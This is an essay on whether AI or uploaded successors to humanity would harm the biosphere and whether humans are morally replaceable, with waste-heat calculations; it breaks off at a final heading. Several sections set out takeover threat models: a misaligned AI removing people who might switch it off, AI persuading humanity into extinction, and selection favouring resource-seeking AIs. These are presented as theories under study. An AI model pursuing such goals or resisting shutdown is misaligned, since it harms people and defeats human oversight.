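# Whether humanity's successors would be good for the Earth, and whether humans can be replaced

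## What successors, ecological harm and replaceability mean

Some philosophers, scientists and technologists believe that intelligent machines could replace humanity on Earth and that the rest of life would be better off if they did. The philosopher Eric Dietrich made this claim explicitly in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007) and urged people to build machines that are morally better than humans, then let humanity go extinct.

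The claim combines a forecast about what humanity's successors would do to forests, oceans and animals with a moral judgement that it is acceptable to replace humanity with something better. Either could be true without the other. Machines could leave every whale in peace and it could still be wrong to make way for them, or making way could be acceptable in principle and still turn out terribly for whales. People who argue about the claim also tend to mean different things by the same words, and some of their disagreements disappear once the words are defined.

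### Kinds of successor

A successor is a being or population that takes humanity's place as the dominant intelligence on Earth. It might be an AI system designed from scratch, an uploaded mind (a human brain copied in enough detail that a computer can run it), or a heavily modified human, still at least partly flesh, whose altered genes or implants have made it very different from *Homo sapiens*. AI systems and uploads are both digital minds, since they run on computer hardware.

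The morally important question is whether anyone now alive, or their children, could be among the successors. If the successors are modified humans, replacement may only mean that parents have unusual children, generation after generation, and nobody has to die early. No living person becomes a designed AI, so any good that such a system enjoys goes to someone else.

Uploading is the disputed case, because it is unclear whether the person survives. In gradual replacement, surgeons or machines would swap the parts of a brain for artificial ones in place, a few at a time. In scan-and-copy, a machine would read the brain's structure, destroying it in the process, and start the mind up elsewhere. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) disputes the view that a person would survive the first procedure but not the second. PhilPapers' *Survey questions*,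 written for a poll of professional philosophers, include uploading as a choice between survival and death. The answer determines whether a world that uploaded everybody would still contain the same people or would have killed them all and kept close copies.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020) ask whether humanity would be extinct if only uploads remained, but decline to answer. Some definitions of humanity would include uploads. The philosopher Émile Torres (2025) collects examples in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*: Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as human any descendants of comparable moral status, biological or not. Bostrom's wording would also include an AI that had killed everyone. Two people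 who agree that human extinction would be a calamity can therefore define humanity so differently that one works towards an outcome the other dreads.

Torres had earlier proposed separate names in Salon (2023). In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* dies out, and in final extinction, it dies out and leaves no successors. A world of uploads alone is then a case of terminal but not final extinction. (Usage varies. In a discussion at Daily Nous, *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, "terminal" implies that there are no successors, and "phyletic extinction" covers a species that turns into a new one, as modified humans would.) Using separate names is better than arguing over the word "humanity", because it avoids substituting a definition for an argument. The names still don't show what happens to individual people, since *Homo sapiens* could end without anyone dying if uploading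 preserves the person.

### Routes to replacement

Successors could kill everyone or crowd people out, or people could choose to have fewer and fewer children until no one was left. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks it is wrong to have children, distinguishes "killing-extinction" from "dying-extinction." Torres reports that he accepts only the second.

Crowding out fits neither label well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how it might happen. Most people get their income from wages, and that income gives them a say in what the economy produces. Once AI does the work more cheaply, money stops flowing mainly to workers. AI systems may then outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until even necessities cost more than many can pay. Efficiency makes this worse, because whoever gets more out of a hectare can offer more for it, so the market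 moves land away from human use. On this account, the efficiency that seems to make a successor better for the planet also helps push people aside.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for assuming that technology advances without interruption while humans steadily decline. In one of them, AI systems run society and nobody ever challenges them. Kulveit and colleagues have an answer to this. Companies that profit from replacing workers also gain the means to shape policy and opinion, so resistance weakens as the need for it grows. It is not yet known whether resistance would weaken fast enough, because no society has gone through this.

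How much it matters how humanity goes extinct depends on what one thinks is bad about extinction. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths along the way. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad as a catastrophe can get, but a free, universal decision to have no children would not be bad at all. A further-loss view also counts whatever the world would lack afterwards. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, held such a view and thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime conceivable. Successors complicate his verdict, because if the machines were happy, less of what he valued would be lost.

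The line between choice and pressure is not sharp either. Torres imagines a superintelligent AI that persuades everyone not to have children, so that humanity dies out over about 120 years. On Torres's account, an equivalence theorist would see nothing wrong with this if the arguments were good and nobody was coerced. But a couple who stay childless because machines have bid up housing prices have also, in a sense, made a choice. Critch and Krueger allow for an extinction that humanity could have stopped at every point but did not.

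The speed at which successors replace humans also matters to whether they would be good for the Earth. If each human generation were half the size of the last, the population would fall from eight billion to about 7,600 in twenty generations, or roughly six centuries. Throughout that time, the Earth's ecosystems would have to support both humans and their successors.

### Four measures of ecological harm

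A successor is ecologically benign if it leaves the biosphere (all life on Earth and the parts of the planet it inhabits) at least as well off as humans would have left it. This is a low standard. Humans have raised the extinction rate far above natural levels, as the ecologist Christopher Johnson writes in *Past and future decline and extinction of species*, and the damage began many thousands of years ago and is now accelerating. A successor that wiped out species at half the human rate would meet the standard, but it might not if humans became less destructive.

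"Well off" is harder to define. One can measure the resources each mind uses, the resources all minds use together, the survival of wild species, or the welfare of individual wild animals, and these measures can easily give different results. In an invented example, eight billion people use 2,500 watts each for all purposes, or 20 trillion watts in total. Digital minds then replace them that are a million times more numerous but use only 2.5 watts each. Energy use per mind falls by a factor of a thousand, but total use rises by the same factor, to 20,000 trillion watts. The effect on a forest depends on the total. The figure per mind is useful for working out how much thinking or happiness is produced for a given amount of damage.

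If all that machinery moved into space and the cities grew over, total use would be as large as before, yet wild species on Earth might flourish. Individual wild animals might not be better off, though. If most of them live short lives that end in hunger or predation, more wilderness could mean more suffering. A successor that cared only about their suffering might prefer a few contented species to many struggling ones, and would then score well on animal welfare but badly on species survival.

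Whether a species has survived depends on which kind of extinction is meant. IPBES, the intergovernmental biodiversity body, distinguishes three kinds in its glossary entry *extinction*: global extinction, the loss of a local population, and functional extinction, in which a species persists in numbers too low to fill its ecological role. Successors who kept only forty rhinoceroses, in a paddock, would have prevented global extinction but not the other two kinds.

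### Replaceability

The idea that one life can make up for the loss of another entered modern ethics through arguments about eating meat. In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen defended eating bacon by arguing that without demand for it there would be no pigs. Peter Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, a chapter of his *Practical Ethics*, calls this the replaceability argument. Jeff McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, traces Singer's own version to the book's first edition, in 1979. As McMahan states it, painlessly killing a being that has no self-awareness can be permissible if one also brings into existence another whose life will contain at least as much good as the first had left to live. An old cow is therefore easier to replace than a calf, because it has less good life left to match.

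*The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* distinguishes two ways to justify breeding animals and killing them. In the first, the animal benefits, because a short happy life is better than no life. In the second, the animal loses but the world gains. Only the second could apply to humanity, because farmers breed pigs in order to kill them, while no living person exists because of a plan to replace them.

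A small numerical example shows what the main theories imply about such a bargain. Ten people are alive, each with 40 good years left. Each good year counts as one unit, and side effects don't count.

| What happens | Good years for the ten | Good years for those who come after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten live on; nobody follows | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| The ten die painlessly now; ten digital minds replace them | 0 | 10 × 60 = 600 | 600 |
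| The ten live on; ten children follow | 400 | 10 × 50 = 500 | 900 |
| The ten live on; ten digital minds follow instead | 400 | 10 × 60 = 600 | 1,000 |
| The ten live on; ten worse-off digital minds follow | 400 | 10 × 30 = 300 | 700 |

The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it. On this view, killing and replacing the ten (600) is better than letting them live on with nobody after them (400), so each of them is replaceable. The species of the replacements makes no difference. Singer saw that if creating happy life is good in itself, the argument supports replacing nearly all humans with a much larger number of small, happy animals, such as mice. The case for machine successors has the same form, with digital minds in place of mice.

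On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. On the strict form, which Singer calls the "prior existence" view, the killing is wrong because the ten lose 400 good years. The newcomers' 600 years do not count in its favour, because without the killing the newcomers would never have existed to miss them. In the last three rows, the ten fare equally well, so unless they mind having no children of their own, the strict view gives no reason to prefer children, better-off machines or worse-off machines as successors. It also gives no reason against creating minds whose lives are pure misery, since they too would otherwise never have existed. McMahan rejects the strict view partly for that reason.

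The last row is a case of the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. A future of 700 looks worse than one of 900, but it is hard to say whom it has harmed. The children were never born, and the worse-off minds have lives worth living that they could not have had otherwise. Parfit's example, which Singer retells, compares two women. One is pregnant and refuses a harmless pill that would cure her fetus of a defect. The other refuses to wait three months before conceiving and has a child with the same defect, when waiting would have given her a different, healthy child. Most people judge the two equally wrong, though only the first woman made her child's life worse. Singer extends the point to climate policy, which changes who meets whom and hence who is born. He concludes that we must give weight to beings who might exist, and that this takes us a step closer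 to replaceability.

McMahan thinks the step fails, and the table supports this. Twenty individuals exist in all whether children or machines follow the first ten. Killing and replacing the ten also gives a total of twenty, but sparing them and creating nobody afterwards gives only ten. A judgement about which individuals to create does not apply to a choice about whether to create any. McMahan compares saving a 20-year-old, who would then live to 80, with creating a new person who would live to 60. Each option yields sixty years of life, but hardly anyone believes that the reasons for saving and for creating are equally strong.

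Singer never meant the replaceability argument to cover people. He argued that self-aware beings want to go on living, and that creating a new being does not make up for thwarting that desire. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why new desires, once created and satisfied, could not outweigh the old one. Singer answered that creating a desire is like taking on a debt, and satisfying the desire only cancels the debt. But everyone dies with some desires unsatisfied, so on this view it would be better if nobody were born. To avoid this conclusion, Singer added a separate, impersonal value in good lives. McMahan points out that this makes people replaceable again, because if the good in a new life can outweigh its own frustrated desires, enough new lives can outweigh someone else's desire to live.

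The same arithmetic threatens McMahan's own position, which gives some weight to creating good lives but much more to the interests of those who already have one. Suppose a newcomer's good year counts for a tenth of a living person's. Ten digital minds with 60 good years each then count for 60, too few to outweigh the 400 good years that the ten people would lose. But 67 digital minds count for 402, and anyone with enough hardware could make that many copies. McMahan therefore gives up utilitarianism and adds a constraint against killing persons that gives way only in extreme conditions. The constraint would presumably also protect existing self-aware machines from being killed and replaced by better models. It does not forbid a generation to have no children and leave the planet to something else.

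## Theories of how machine successors would treat the living world

Nobody has seen a machine civilization, so forecasts of how one would treat forests, oceans and animals rest on reasoning about what such machines would need and want. James Lovelock, a British chemist and inventor, made the best-known hopeful forecast in *Novacene* (2019). He thought AI systems would soon design successors that would think about 10,000 times faster than people and would look after the Earth because their own survival depended on it. He called these successors "cyborgs", although he meant machines with no flesh.

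### Lovelock's argument

Lovelock's reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Electronic life cannot survive on an overheated Earth.
2. Organic life keeps the Earth cool.
3. The machines will understand both facts and will want to survive.
4. Therefore the machines will protect organic life, including people.

In *Gaia's Fever*, an excerpt from the book, Lovelock gives 47°C as the temperature limit for any kind of life on an ocean planet, including silicon-based intelligence. Another extract, reprinted in Peter Fisk's *James Lovelock at 100* (2019), gives the limit as "close to 50C". Lovelock granted that electronics might in theory work at 200°C. But on a planet that is mostly sea, heat evaporates water, the vapour traps more heat, and beyond some point the process cannot stop. As the planet became more like Venus, the ocean would turn into supercritical steam, a fluid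 between liquid and gas that dissolves rock and would soon destroy any machine on the surface.

This gives machines a reason to prevent a catastrophe, but only a weak reason to keep the climate that present species need. The Earth's average temperature is about 15°C. Lovelock thought it very unlikely that the whole surface would approach 47°C in the imaginable future, though he suspected that an average of 30°C might be a tipping point. He also wrote that the sea becomes a near-desert where its surface is warmer than about 15°C, because warm water floats on the cold water below and cuts off nutrients. By his figures, machines could let the average rise to 25°C and remain comfortable, but much of the ocean would have too few nutrients to support abundant life.

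The threat is also very distant. The Sun brightens as it ages, and Lovelock gave organic life several hundred million more years before the heat becomes too much. A mind that runs 10,000 times faster than a human one would experience 300 million years as three trillion. In *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future* (Powell, 2019), Lovelock says the machines may not worry about anything so far off. He was also concerned that an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could come sooner and kill much of the life that removes carbon dioxide from the air, and a planet that was already warm would have less margin for error. A long-lived machine might well worry about that, but it might respond by building a cooling system more likely than a forest to survive such a disaster.

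### Whether life keeps the Earth cool

The second premise comes from the Gaia hypothesis, which Lovelock developed with the biologist Lynn Margulis in the 1970s. According to the hypothesis, life and its surroundings form a system that keeps the Earth habitable. Life cools the planet mainly by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Plants absorb the gas, their roots speed up the chemical breakdown of rock, which binds more of it, and sea creatures lock it into shells that become chalk and limestone.

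Critics asked how natural selection could produce a thermostat for a whole planet. In 1983 Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson answered with a computer model called Daisyworld. *Our Cyborg Progeny*, the London Review of Books' review of *Novacene*, describes the model. Black and white daisies grow on a planet whose sun slowly brightens. Black daisies absorb heat, so they do well while the planet is cold, and they warm it. As the temperature rises, white daisies, which reflect sunlight, spread at their expense and cool the planet. The temperature stays steady although no daisy aims at that. But Lovelock and Watson chose daisies whose colour helps both the plant and the planet, and real organisms need not be like that. Watson later moved away from Lovelock's view. He suggested that complex life could only have evolved on a planet whose climate had stayed stable, so observers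 should expect to find that their planet's climate had been stable, whatever the cause.

Toby Tyrrell, an Earth system scientist at the University of Southampton, tested the Gaia hypothesis against the evidence in his book *On Gaia* and rejected it. *New book finds Gaia Hypothesis implausible* (2013), the university's announcement, gives his reasons: no observation needs Gaia to explain it, nobody has shown why natural selection would produce it, and Lovelock's main arguments are either mistaken or support other explanations equally well. In *Gaia* (2014), a University of Southampton interview, Tyrrell gives examples of life helping to make conditions worse for itself. Life helped to lower carbon dioxide to levels at which ice ages could happen, though changes in the Earth's orbit set their timing. During the ice ages, about half of the world's vegetation died, and falling sea levels drained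 most of the shallow waters where marine life is richest. Microbes also keep most nitrogen in a form that only a few specialized organisms can use, so many living things go short of it. Tyrrell prefers the idea of coevolution, in which life and the environment shape each other but the outcome need not suit life.

Tyrrell (2020), in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, simulated 100,000 planets, gave each a random set of climate feedbacks, and ran each one 100 times through three billion years of random shocks. About 9% stayed habitable in at least one run, and only one planet did so in all 100. Tyrrell concludes that the Earth stayed habitable through both stabilizing feedbacks and luck. The simulation does not separate living from non-living feedbacks, so it cannot show how much life contributed. It does suggest that a long record of stability does not guarantee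 future stability, which would matter to machines that planned to rely on that record.

The Gaia hypothesis still has defenders. *A Gaian Habitable Zone* (2023) presents self-regulation as a statistical tendency, with a planet that has life probably moving towards it, though not smoothly. But Lovelock's forecast about machines depends on his narrower claim that the Earth would become too hot for them without organic life. Several groups have modelled what a planet without life would be like.

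*Climate Cycling on Early Mars Caused by the Carbonate-Silicate Cycle* (2016) estimates that if land plants vanished from the Earth today, the carbon dioxide in the soil would fall to about a thirtieth of its present level, and rock would break down about 5.5 times more slowly. Carbon dioxide would then build up in the air until the extra warmth brought the breakdown of rock back to its old rate. The Earth's temperature would settle at about 22°C, 7 degrees warmer than now.

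Gilbert-Janizek, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies*, simulated an Earth that never had life, from its core to its atmosphere. Its surface stayed between 12°C and 24°C for 4.5 billion years, although the Sun brightened by about 30%. Volcanoes released carbon dioxide, and rock removed it faster when the planet was warmer. The team adjusted the clouds to make the final temperature match that of the preindustrial Earth, so the match is not evidence that the model is right. The small variation in temperature before then is more informative. The adjustment left cloud cover unrealistically low, at 8%, and the model also assumes that minerals would form in a lifeless sea about as well as they do with the help of shell-making creatures.

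A third model's results are closer to Lovelock's view. *The effect of a biosphere on the habitable timespan of stagnant-lid planets* (2024) compares stagnant-lid planets, whose crust is a single unbroken plate, with and without life. The lifeless ones heat up steadily to about 80°C and then lose their oceans. Those with life stay below about 35°C for almost all of their habitable period. The result may not apply to the Earth, because its crust consists of moving plates that recycle carbon.

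Life probably cools the Earth, and Tyrrell's coevolution allows for that. But if the two models of the Earth are roughly right, its surface without plants would still be more than 20 degrees below Lovelock's limit. In that case, organic life would help keep machines cool, but they could survive without it. Tyrrell's result also suggests that machines might not rely on organic life, because they would have a reason to build their own feedbacks if they could not count on natural ones.

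### What the machines would keep

Even if machines needed help with cooling, they could get it without protecting much of nature. Powell (2019), in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, reports that Lovelock himself suggested they might cover large areas of the Earth with mirrors. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* takes him to mean that machines would use such methods as well as preserving life. Keeping both cooling systems would be prudent at first, but whether machines kept the living one would depend on what they had to give up for it, such as the space that forests and oceans occupy.

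Even if machines kept plants, they might not keep people. In *James Lovelock*, a BBC Science Focus interview, Lovelock said that plants must stay because something has to turn sunlight into energy and food. He said the human contribution was more a matter of intelligence. But the machines would have plenty of intelligence themselves, so this is an odd reason for them to keep people. The reviewer in the London Review of Books also doubts that humans are needed to control the climate, and wonders whether the machines would keep them out of nostalgia.

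Machines would not need many kinds of plant either. If they wanted only to remove carbon dioxide, they could plant the few species that did it fastest and clear the rest. A planet of algae tanks and eucalyptus plantations might have a cool climate, but it would be disastrous for wild species.

Lovelock did not expect even this arrangement to last. In Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), another extract from the book, he writes that the machines will need the organic world "initially at least", and later that the new epoch will end nearly four billion years of biological life. Both can be true if machines first protect organic life and later replace it. He suggests that machines, which do not need oxygen, might replace green plants and trees with photovoltaic plants and battery-bearing trees. Oxygen would then fall and the sky would turn brown. *What Can We Learn from James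 Lovelock’s latest book Novacene* quotes his remark that self-regulation would no longer aim at sustaining "our form of biosphere alone". He thought this electronic world might last about a billion years.

Lovelock also wondered whether the machines would stay on Earth. In the extract that Peter Fisk reprints, he asks why they should remain on a planet with so much water and oxygen, and suggests that they might move to Mars. But he told BBC Science Focus that nowhere in the Solar System, and certainly not Mars, would suit them better than the Earth. If they left, they might do the biosphere no further harm, but they would also stop protecting it.

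The peace that *Novacene* forecasts between machines and living things would last until machines could replace what living things do for them. That might not take long. If machines thought 10,000 times faster than humans, as Lovelock suggests they could, they would get through a century's worth of human thinking in under four days, though building things would take them longer. Such successors might therefore look ecologically benign at first but not remain so.

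### Machines that value nature, or leave it alone

Another hopeful theory is that machines would appreciate nature even if they did not need it. Zoltan Istvan, a transhumanist writer, argues in an essay for Merion West that an AI as intelligent as a person would prefer a stable planet with many species and renewable resources to a wasteland, as he thinks any intelligent person would. But people prefer such a planet partly because they eat, breathe and fall ill, and partly because they evolved to enjoy green places. A machine would share none of these reasons unless somebody gave it similar tastes. Istvan also raises the possibility that an AI would care about the Earth and conclude that people should go.

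Curiosity might protect the living world better than taste would. Species evolved over billions of years, and no machine could reconstruct most of them once they were extinct, so a machine that wanted to understand the world would have a reason to preserve them. But it might learn what it wanted from stored genomes, detailed scans and a few specimens, and it might learn still more from experiments that conservationists would forbid. Curiosity would protect wild nature only if the machine found intact nature more interesting than anything it could make from the same materials.

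Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to spare the Earth because their future lay in space. In his essay *Pigs in Cyberspace*, he argues that human bodies suit the Earth and cope badly with space, whereas machines have already travelled farther than people and will claim space as they grow cleverer. *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec by Dike Blair* describes the space-dwelling beings he imagined, which resemble huge branching bushes with trillions of atom-sized fingers. Far more sunlight is available in space, since the Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light.

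But in the same essay, Moravec predicts that these machines will transform whatever they occupy, until little of their territory remains undeveloped and success depends on making better use of the matter they already hold. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, part of which Elon University preserves, he describes a company that goes bankrupt and leaves its research robots unsupervised in space. The robots become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" and turn all the local materials into more machines, which creates a serious problem for the retired humans on Earth. In this scenario, the Earth is safe only if the machines never return or something stops them.

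### Competition for resources

Pessimists think there may be many machines, and that those that seek the most resources and influence may win. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution happens in any population whose members differ, pass on their traits, and spread more or less successfully because of them, even without genes. AI systems fit this description, since developers build many kinds, base new versions on old ones and copy what works. Companies and armies that let machines act with less supervision gain an advantage over those that hold back. After many rounds, the machines that remain are those best at gaining resources and influence, whatever their makers intended.

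Hendrycks writes mainly about the danger to people, but the same reasoning applies to a forest. Suppose that 99% of machines leave wild land alone and 1% build on it, and that the builders' numbers grow 2% a year faster as a result. The proportions would reverse in about 460 years, even if no machine was hostile to wild land or changed how it treated it. If machines multiplied fast enough for the builders to gain that 2% every week, the reversal would take about nine years.

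In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that AI development looks more like the domestication of animals. People choose which systems to copy and can choose obedient ones, much as breeders chose docile dogs. Boudry and Friederich accept that the danger would be grave if AI systems went feral and reproduced without supervision. But humans would no longer make that choice in a world that successors already ran, so the reply is less reassuring about how successors would treat the living world than about the next few years.

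Lovelock leaned both ways on whether natural selection would shape machines. He told BBC Science Focus that the organism with the most offspring succeeds, and that he expected the same of machines. But he wrote in *Novacene* that machines would correct copying errors at once and that deliberate selection would replace natural selection. If so, a machine that cared about whales could make sure that its descendants cared too, but a rival's descendants could still care about something else. To stop selection from favouring the rival, one successor would have to control everything, or several would have to agree on limits and enforce them.

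Lovelock also told the NZ Herald that earlier forms of life continued to exist when mammals appeared. This is true, but mammals depend on plants and other animals for food. Machines would run on electricity, so the precedent does not show that they would coexist with living things.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes in detail a competitive economy in which humanity's successors are uploaded minds, which he calls "ems". Because anyone can copy a willing worker, wages fall until they barely cover the hardware, energy, cooling and space needed to run a mind. Ems do not need food, clean air or drinking water, and they can take their holidays in simulated woods. They crowd into a few very dense cities, while biological humans live elsewhere off their investments.

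Ems could leave most of the Earth alone, because they would not need farms and their cities would cover only a small part of it. But Hanson expects the em economy to double about once a month, which would make it nearly 17 million times as large after two years. Some of that growth would come from better computers and would need no more land or energy, but it is hard to believe that all of it would. The effect of so much computing on the climate depends on its waste heat, which would have to be calculated. The market would also put land to whatever use paid most, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, and ems would lose little of practical value if the woods disappeared.

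Ems have one advantage over designed AI systems because, as copies of people, they would start with human feelings about animals and landscapes. But Hanson expects most ems to descend from fewer than a thousand originals, whom the market would select for productivity. What happens to forests might then depend on whether a few hundred exceptionally hard-working people liked them, and on whether their copies had the means to act on that feeling.

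### Surroundings that suit hardware

Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organizer who has written up much of Landry's argument, think the outcome would be bad even if machines started out with good intentions. They argue that machines able to maintain themselves will gradually change their surroundings to suit the material the machines are made of, or their substrate. They call this process substrate-needs convergence.

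Landry and Ellen's argument begins with machines that can make and repair all their own parts. The parts and their software vary, because the machines keep learning and because things wear out or go wrong. Every part also affects its surroundings in unplanned ways. When an effect helps parts of that kind last or multiply, those parts become more common, and so does the effect. The process therefore favours surroundings that suit hardware. Making hardware involves great heat, extreme purity and poisonous chemicals, while living cells need liquid water, mild temperatures and a steady supply of nutrients, so organic life dies as the surroundings change. The outcome is much like Lovelock's brown sky, though he thought machines would choose it, while Landry and Ellen think it would happen without the machines intending it.

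Landry and Ellen argue that even an intelligent machine could never keep up with correcting the drift. Its control system can track only some of the effects that the machine's parts have on a complicated world, and the control system is itself made of parts that have such effects. This seems right about perfect control, but imperfect control can still work for a long time. An animal's cells can mutate and multiply at its expense, yet its body usually holds them in check for years. Machines could also keep their harshest processes indoors. A chip factory, for example, needs air far cleaner than any forest's and gets it by filtering the air inside the building.

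The disagreement is therefore partly about speed. Landry and Ellen argue that machines would change the planet in a particular direction, but nobody has measured how fast. Their argument would matter a great deal if the change were noticeable within a few centuries, but much less if it took a billion years, because the brightening Sun would make the Earth uninhabitable first.

### Goals that use up the Earth

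Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a single machine could destroy the living world, without competition among many machines or gradual change. Developers train an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves as they want, rather than writing its goals into it directly, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will pursue once it is far more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect its goals to resemble only loosely what its makers intended. Whatever those goals are, more matter and energy would probably help the system achieve them. The Earth is the nearest supply, and people might try to switch the system off or build a rival to it. The system would therefore remove people and use the planet for its own purposes, destroying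 the forests and oceans too, even if it felt no malice towards any of them.

Some goals would not lead a machine to use up the planet. A machine whose goal was to have a fixed number of things might stop once it had them, and one whose goal was to disturb the world as little as possible might do almost nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a machine with a modest goal may still use resources on spare parts, defences and a way to check its results. They can also point out that if a machine has several goals, a single goal without a limit is enough to make it use up the planet. Both points have some merit, but they make the conclusion depend on what training produces, which theory cannot establish.

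A different reply draws on Moravec's point about the size of space. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a machine that could use the rest would give up very little by sparing the Earth. Yudkowsky has answered that having plenty is not a reason to give any of it away. His example is the businessman Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion. Roughly the same fraction of that is $77, but a stranger who asked Arnault for $77 would probably not get it.

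The comparison shows that wealth alone is not enough, but that a little goodwill would be, because anyone who cared even slightly about the stranger could hand over the money without missing it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued against Soares that a machine might pick up some faint concern for existing creatures from its training, which could be enough for it to spare them if doing so took almost no resources. But sparing them might take more at the start, because machines would begin on the Earth, with its mines and factories close at hand, and a machine in a hurry to reach space might use up a good deal of the planet. A faint concern for people also might not extend to other species, such as beetles.

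### Depending on the biosphere or valuing it

The hopeful and the gloomy theorists disagree less about the early years than they seem to. Machines that still relied on living things would have a reason to look after them, and Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this as readily as Lovelock. Lovelock himself expected this reliance to end, with machines finding substitutes for plants and organic life dying out. The theorists disagree about what would restrain the machines once they no longer needed living things. Istvan assumes that they would value a living planet, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that they probably would not, and Hendrycks, Landry and Ellen doubt that good values would survive competition or drift. Moravec's machines might neither need nor value the biosphere, and would spare it only until they had a use for the Earth.

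Greater intelligence would not determine which of these assumptions is right, because it would make a machine better at either saving a forest or doing without one, depending on its values. Researchers can test what present AI models value, but a successor's values could change as it redesigned itself or came under pressure from any rivals.

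## Calculations of energy use and waste heat

Humanity's successors would need energy whatever they valued, and using energy heats a planet. Even machines that cared about wildlife would overheat it if they ran enough computers on the Earth's surface. The energy needed to do that can be calculated from physics, so this part of the ecological forecast is easier to check than guesses about motives.

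### Why energy use warms a planet

A computer turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. The energy used by other machines also becomes heat, but more slowly. A car's motion turns into heat in its brakes, its tyres and the air, and lamplight warms whatever absorbs it. A planet can lose this waste heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more.

Waste heat would warm the Earth even if nobody emitted carbon dioxide. A fusion reactor releases energy that hydrogen has held for billions of years, and all of it becomes heat that the Earth would not otherwise have to lose. Coal and uranium also add heat this way. Wind turbines add little or none, because they use energy that sunlight has already supplied and that would have turned into heat anyway.

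Humanity's waste heat currently warms the Earth very little. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025) estimates it at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts of warming from the greenhouse gases that people have added. The paper then calculates what would happen if energy use kept growing.

Their calculation treats the Earth as a single surface with a single temperature. Sunlight arrives at S = 1,360 watts per square metre. The Earth catches it on a disc but spreads it over a sphere with four times the area, so the average is S/4, or 340 watts. The Earth reflects a fraction A of this (its albedo, about 0.3) and absorbs the other 238 watts. Waste heat adds Q. A surface at temperature T, in kelvins, radiates σT⁴, where σ is a physical constant. Greenhouse gases send part of that back down, so only a fraction τ escapes. The temperature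 is steady when the heat coming in equals the heat going out:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

Without waste heat, the temperature would be T₀, and S(1 − A)/4 would equal τσT₀⁴. Dividing the first equation by the second removes τ and σ, which leaves a formula for the warming, ΔT:

ΔT = T₀ × {[1 + 4Q/(S(1 − A))]^(1/4) − 1}

For small amounts of heat, the warming is close to T₀Q/(S(1 − A)). The Earth's T₀ is about 288 kelvins, or 15°C, so each extra watt per square metre warms the planet by about 0.3 degrees.

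### How soon growth would overheat the Earth

Balbi and Lingam use three thresholds for warming. A rapid rise of about 6 degrees might make biodiversity collapse worldwide, because species that could stand the heat would lose others they depend on. With about 12 degrees of warming, heat stress would make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for placental mammals, including humans. With about 42 degrees of warming, the average temperature would be 57°C, and so much water vapour would rise high into the atmosphere that the planet would gradually lose its water to space.

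Balbi and Lingam conclude that if energy use grows by about 1% a year, a planet like the Earth stops being habitable within roughly 1,000 years. They count from the start of exponential growth, which on Earth was around 1800. People already use 30 times as much energy as they did then, and the table starts from today's 0.04 watts instead. Its figures follow from Balbi and Lingam's formula but are not their own.

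| Warming | Waste heat needed (watts per square metre) | Multiple of today's | Years at 1% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 3.3 | 80 | 440 | 32 |
| 6 degrees | 20 | 510 | 630 | 45 |
| 12 degrees | 42 | 1,060 | 700 | 50 |
| 42 degrees | 172 | 4,300 | 840 | 60 |

The 15% column shows what would happen if successors' total energy use grew about as fast as AI's electricity use has grown recently. Humanity's total energy use has grown by only about 2% a year since industrialization began.

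The formula probably underestimates the warming, because it leaves out changes in the climate that would amplify it. For one forecast of waste heat in the United States and western Europe by 2100, the formula gives 0.36 degrees of warming, while detailed climate simulations give 0.44 to 0.54. But errors of this size hardly affect the dates. Even if the true warming were twice as large, each threshold would arrive about 70 years sooner at 1% growth, or five years sooner at 15%.

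By the same formula, a population of digital minds a million times as numerous as people, each using 2.5 watts, would produce about 39 watts per square metre and warm the Earth by 11 degrees. In Hanson's economy of uploaded minds, output doubles every month. Even if energy use doubled only once a year, warming would reach one degree in six to seven years and the 42-degree threshold after twelve.

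Waste heat also weakens Lovelock's argument that machines and living things have a common interest in a cool planet. His limit for machines is an average temperature of 47°C, 32 degrees above the present average. Reaching it would take about 125 watts of waste heat per square metre, six times the amount needed to reach the 6-degree threshold for a collapse of biodiversity. If machines limited warming only to protect themselves, they could pass that threshold about 180 years before reaching their own limit if energy use grew by 1% a year, or 13 years before if it grew by 15%.

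### AI's growth rate applied to all energy

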